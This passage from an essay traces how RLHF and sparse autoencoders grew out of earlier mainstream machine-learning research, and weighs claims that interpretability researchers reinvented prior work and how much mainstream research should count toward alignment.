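To save the engineer's time, the algorithm chose which behaviour to show next, using ideas from online recommendation and from software that helps people find a suitable image rendering. Alignment was not part of the motivation. The algorithm needed only a couple of dozen rankings to learn a competent policy in two simulations, one of a car on a hill and one of cancer treatment.

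Five years later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did have alignment in mind, and cited concerns about systems whose objectives differ from human values. They said openly that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues. Their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson and colleagues (2012). To turn comparisons into rewards, they used a statistical model that Bradley and Terry had published in 1952:

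$$P(1\succ2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the estimated total rewards in two video clips. If they are 3 and 2, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 71%. Their rule for choosing which clips to show resembled one by Daniel and colleagues (2014), whose work on active reward learning is on Leech's list. Choosing clips this way made performance worse on some tasks.

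Christiano and colleagues' new contribution was making learning from human comparisons work with deep neural networks. Akrour and colleagues had used hand-made features on simple tasks, and their continuous tasks had only four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom. They asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds instead of whole attempts. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work but needed less than ten times as much human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

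Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, then moved the method to text. They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and used PPO, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. Without some constraint, a language model can drift into text that scores well but reads badly, so they subtracted a penalty:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

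The reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r$. Training subtracts a penalty of $\beta \ln(\pi/\rho)$ from this score, where $\rho$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the original and newly trained models assign to the answer. If training has made an answer four times as likely, the penalty is about $1.4\beta$. The penalty came from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, who used rewards based on music theory. After the model was trained with 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original's 86% of the time. On summaries, the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences, possibly because raters relied on quick checks for accuracy.

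OpenAI later used the method to train GPT-3 to follow a broad range of written instructions, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes.

| Step | Borrowed | New |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, robots | Preference learning, ways of choosing questions | Competent behaviour from few rankings |
| 2017, games and simulated bodies | The basic approach, the 1952 model, reinforcement learning algorithms | Neural networks, short clips, much harder tasks |
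| 2019, text | The 2017 method, pretrained language models, PPO, the penalty | The combination |
| 2022, instructions | The same method, GPT-3 | A much wider range of tasks |

Mainstream researchers supplied the idea and most of the parts, while alignment researchers chose the parts, combined them and made the result work on systems people cared about. Both contributions were large, but it is hard to say how much later RLHF would have arrived without either group. Ziegler and colleagues report that Böhm and colleagues, working on summarization at the same time, also learned a reward function from human evaluations and optimized it with reinforcement learning. Mainstream researchers might well have reached RLHF for language models on their own, though perhaps more slowly or on a smaller scale.

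How much mainstream research belongs in this history also depends on how far back one traces each method. RLHF for text needed pretrained language models, but it would be absurd to count all language-model research as alignment work, because that research also created the systems that need aligning. A more useful test is whether alignment researchers would otherwise have had to do the work themselves. The papers on learning from preferences clearly meet this test.

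### From image patches to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have an even longer history outside alignment. They are a form of sparse dictionary learning, which tries to describe each item in a dataset as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In a common version, the researcher looks for a dictionary $D$ and amounts $a$ that minimize

$$\|x-Da\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|a_j|$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of $x$, and the second penalizes using too much of the dictionary.

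Suppose a network stores three concepts in two dimensions, as the directions $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$. An activation of $(0.5,0.87)$ could mean that the first two concepts are present with strength 1, or that they have strength 2 and the third has strength 1, since equal amounts of all three cancel out. The method picks the first explanation because its penalty is $2\lambda$ rather than $5\lambda$. That is the right choice if concepts are usually rare. If all three are present in equal amounts, the activation is zero and the method detects none of them.

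To study vision, Olshausen and Field (1996) fitted a sparse code to patches of natural photographs and got a dictionary of small, oriented edges, similar to what cells in the visual cortex respond to. Arora and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They found that the embedding of a word with several meanings, such as "tie", was roughly a sum of directions for those meanings. Sparse coding could recover the directions, with about 2,000 dictionary entries for the whole vocabulary and at most five for each word.

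Solving the minimization separately for every input is slow. An autoencoder instead learns one network that computes the amounts in a single pass and another that rebuilds the input from them. To get better features for classifying images, Makhzani and Frey (2013) proposed a k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ largest amounts and sets the others to zero. With $k=2$, amounts of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.9, 0, 0.7 and 0. Subramanian and colleagues (2018) used a variant to make word embeddings easier for people to interpret. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites their paper as one of several examples of language researchers' longstanding interest in sparse encoding.

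Mainstream researchers also applied dictionary learning to transformers. Yun and colleagues (2021), including Olshausen, used it on the internal activations of BERT, a language model from Google.

Alignment researchers came to sparse autoencoders because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied this in small networks that stored more concepts than they had dimensions. They called the phenomenon superposition and discussed learning a larger set of directions as one remedy. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed using sparse autoencoders for this in December 2022. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and a team at Anthropic led by Bricken both reported that the features they found in small language models were easier to interpret than individual neurons. OpenAI researchers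 later returned to the k-sparse design from 2013 and trained a version with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

Sparse autoencoders came almost entirely from mainstream research. Alignment researchers gave a reason to use them on language models, scaled them up considerably, and did a great deal of work to check what the features do. But a method's popularity with alignment researchers doesn't show that it helps with alignment. Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders didn't improve on ordinary probes for classification. In early 2024, someone might have counted Makhzani and Frey's paper as a major contribution because so many alignment researchers were using similar methods. A year later, they would have had to lower that estimate.

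### Casper's charge of reinvention

Alignment researchers clearly cited the earlier work behind RLHF. Casper argued in *EIS V* (2023) that safety researchers working on interpretability were much worse at citing their predecessors, and had renamed or repeated a lot of existing work. Casper had heard people in the community advise newcomers to start projects without reading much of the literature. In a survey Casper co-wrote, work from that community made up a significant part of only four of the 21 subsections on methods.

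Superposition was one of the main examples. Arora and colleagues had already used that word for embeddings that combine several meanings. Other mainstream researchers had been studying "entangled" representations since at least 2012 and had developed many ways to disentangle them. When Elhage and colleagues proposed a new component that makes neurons in a layer compete, Casper pointed out that AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, had also used a form of competition. Casper accepted that later safety papers discussed related work more thoroughly, but thought the separate vocabulary had already isolated the two groups from each other.

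Another example came from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Burns and colleagues (2022) had trained a probe without telling it which statements were true. They gave it pairs of opposite answers to the same question and minimized

$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two answers. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, so the probe has to commit itself. The paper called this contrast-consistent search. Casper found the approach promising but said it was really contrastive probing, and complained that the paper didn't engage with earlier research on probes.

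Readers were divided over Casper's examples of reinvention. One saw the same problem in work on learning human values, and suspected that causal scrubbing, a safety team's method for testing explanations of a network, duplicated research on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. Another thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for some of the examples. A third defended reinvention because describing an old idea in a new way can help people make progress with it.

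In the most useful reply, a commenter said that it is normal for groups to study the same topic in different terms, and that nobody can read everything, but that it is a problem if a group claims an already published result as new or wastes effort because it didn't know about the earlier work. To show that this problem had occurred, the commenter said, Casper would need to compare particular results, since two papers on the same concept seldom do the same technical work. Casper had said earlier in the exchange that the difference in terminology had been personally confusing and limiting, but the commenter wanted more specific examples.

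By that standard, the charge is truer of some methods than others. Arora and colleagues anticipated both the idea of superposition and a method for undoing it, though only for word embeddings. Disentanglement research is less similar to the work on superposition. It usually aims for each dimension of a network to represent one thing, which is impossible with three concepts and two dimensions unless someone adds a dimension. Burns and colleagues used an old kind of probe, but their condition that opposite answers should have opposite probabilities seems to have been new.

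### How "mechanistic" came to describe a community

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how two groups could study the same models for years with little contact. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when most interpretability research was about images and consisted largely of heat maps. Olah wanted a name for using a network's weights to work out the steps it carries out, which was new in computer vision.

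In 2021 Olah and several colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been looking inside language models since at least 2016, with probes, studies of individual neurons and other methods that would be familiar to Olah's group. They had also run a popular workshop since 2018. But the newcomers mostly came from outside NLP, and many cared about interpretability because they thought AI might threaten humanity. Many NLP researchers didn't know about the newcomers, who published mainly on blogs and forums until mid-2023. Some of the newcomers opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous research.

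As a result, Saphra and Wiegreffe say, people use the term in four ways:

- The narrow technical meaning is research that finds the causal steps between a network's input and output.
- The broad technical meaning is any research on a network's internals.
- The narrow cultural meaning is research by people from the community that grew up around Olah's work.
- The broad cultural meaning is all interpretability research, especially on language models.

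The cultural meanings of "mechanistic" can lead to inconsistent labels. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A popular guide by Neel Nanda classed this technique as mechanistic and credited it to a 2022 paper, but classed the paper as not mechanistic. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two NLP teams had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

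Missing the earlier literature caused practical problems, because NLP researchers had already learned how probes can mislead. In badly designed experiments, probes had appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and researchers had developed better baselines in response. Someone who starts using probes without knowing this can easily repeat the mistake.

Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the NLP side, and much of their evidence of a clash comes from social media posts, so they may overstate how often mechanistic researchers repeated old work. Their observation that NLP researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" as funding and students moved towards it is easier to check, and it matters for counting safety papers. Interpretability is the largest subject in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Some of those papers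 may come from NLP researchers who relabelled their work but barely changed it. Funding calls can also cause this kind of relabelling.

### Has the separation narrowed?

There are signs that academic and safety researchers, at least senior ones, had begun working together on interpretability by 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations, as well as academics such as David Bau, Mor Geva and Geiger. Casper was also a co-author. A few months later, Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, organised a joint meeting of academic and industry researchers, for which Potts wrote a discussion paper, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). So Geiger and Potts, two of the three researchers whose work on causal abstraction had seemed to go unnoticed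 in 2023, were taking part in shared projects two years later.

The literature is also changing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, includes probes and attribution methods from the wider NLP field and treats them as possible complements to mechanistic analysis, or even substitutes for it. But *Mechanist* (2026) found in August that researchers often describe closely related mechanisms in different terms, and its database had to include research blogs that ordinary academic indexes leave out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academics haven't broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". This finding doesn't fit well with Saphra and Wiegreffe's account.

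The numerical evidence is weaker than these examples. *What holds AI safety together?* maps co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to one connected network, and universities were more central to it than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. However, the researchers hand-picked the papers to represent what practitioners see as the canon, so the network can show how academics and companies collaborate within safety, but not whether either group works with mainstream researchers. Universities may also look more central than they are. A commenter noted that safety fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, and the researchers replied that fellows may also list their universities as their affiliation. Roytburg and Miller measured the gap between safety and ethics, not the gap between safety and mainstream research.

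The separation looks less unusual in comparison with other fields. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) examined citations in papers from 2015 to 2024 and found that researchers in NLP, machine learning and computer vision cited their own field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would by chance. The most isolated pair was NLP and vision, the boundary that Olah's group crossed. Some of the missing citations may therefore have had little to do with AI safety, since a vision researcher who moved into NLP for commercial reasons might have missed the same papers.

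The most direct test would be to measure how often alignment papers cite mainstream ones and whether that rate is rising, but none of these studies does this.

### What histories leave out

Histories like these start with a method in use and trace the earlier work behind it, so they leave out research that didn't lead to such a method. Christiano and colleagues named ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, but credited only three of the teams behind those papers with parts of their own algorithm. This small field already happened to be close to an alignment problem. The share of papers that led to alignment methods must be far lower in machine learning as a whole.

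To estimate a relevance discount, someone would have to start with papers and trace their influence forward. They could pick 1,000 mainstream papers from 2012 at random, look for later alignment research that relied on each one, and do the same for papers labelled as alignment research. The two lineages show that some mainstream papers have been extremely useful, but they are compatible with an average discount of either 80% or 99%.

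Five years passed between *APRIL* and the 2017 paper, and 27 between Olshausen and Field's paper and the first sparse autoencoders that clearly worked on language models. If these delays are typical, most of the mainstream research published this year won't help alignment until the 2030s, and people who expect very advanced AI before then should give that research less weight. AI systems that can search and combine old literature may shorten the delay, but they would make existing papers more useful too.

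New alignment research can also be just as valuable after mainstream research has produced useful methods. Once RLHF worked, developers needed to know how language models exploit reward models and how to prevent it, which led to much of the work on ensembles of reward models. The mainstream research behind RLHF probably gave alignment researchers more good projects to work on in 2023.

Duplication is also hard to count. If safety researchers independently develop something mainstream researchers already had, the mainstream work was clearly relevant, which is evidence against discounting it very heavily. But it didn't save the safety researchers any time. Suppose there are 100 labelled researchers, relevant mainstream research is equivalent to another 43, and 20 of the labelled researchers are unknowingly repeating some of it. The total is 143, but only 123 researchers' worth of distinct work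 is getting done. A newcomer who knew the older literature could free those 20 to do something else, and might achieve more that way than by becoming the 101st labelled researcher.
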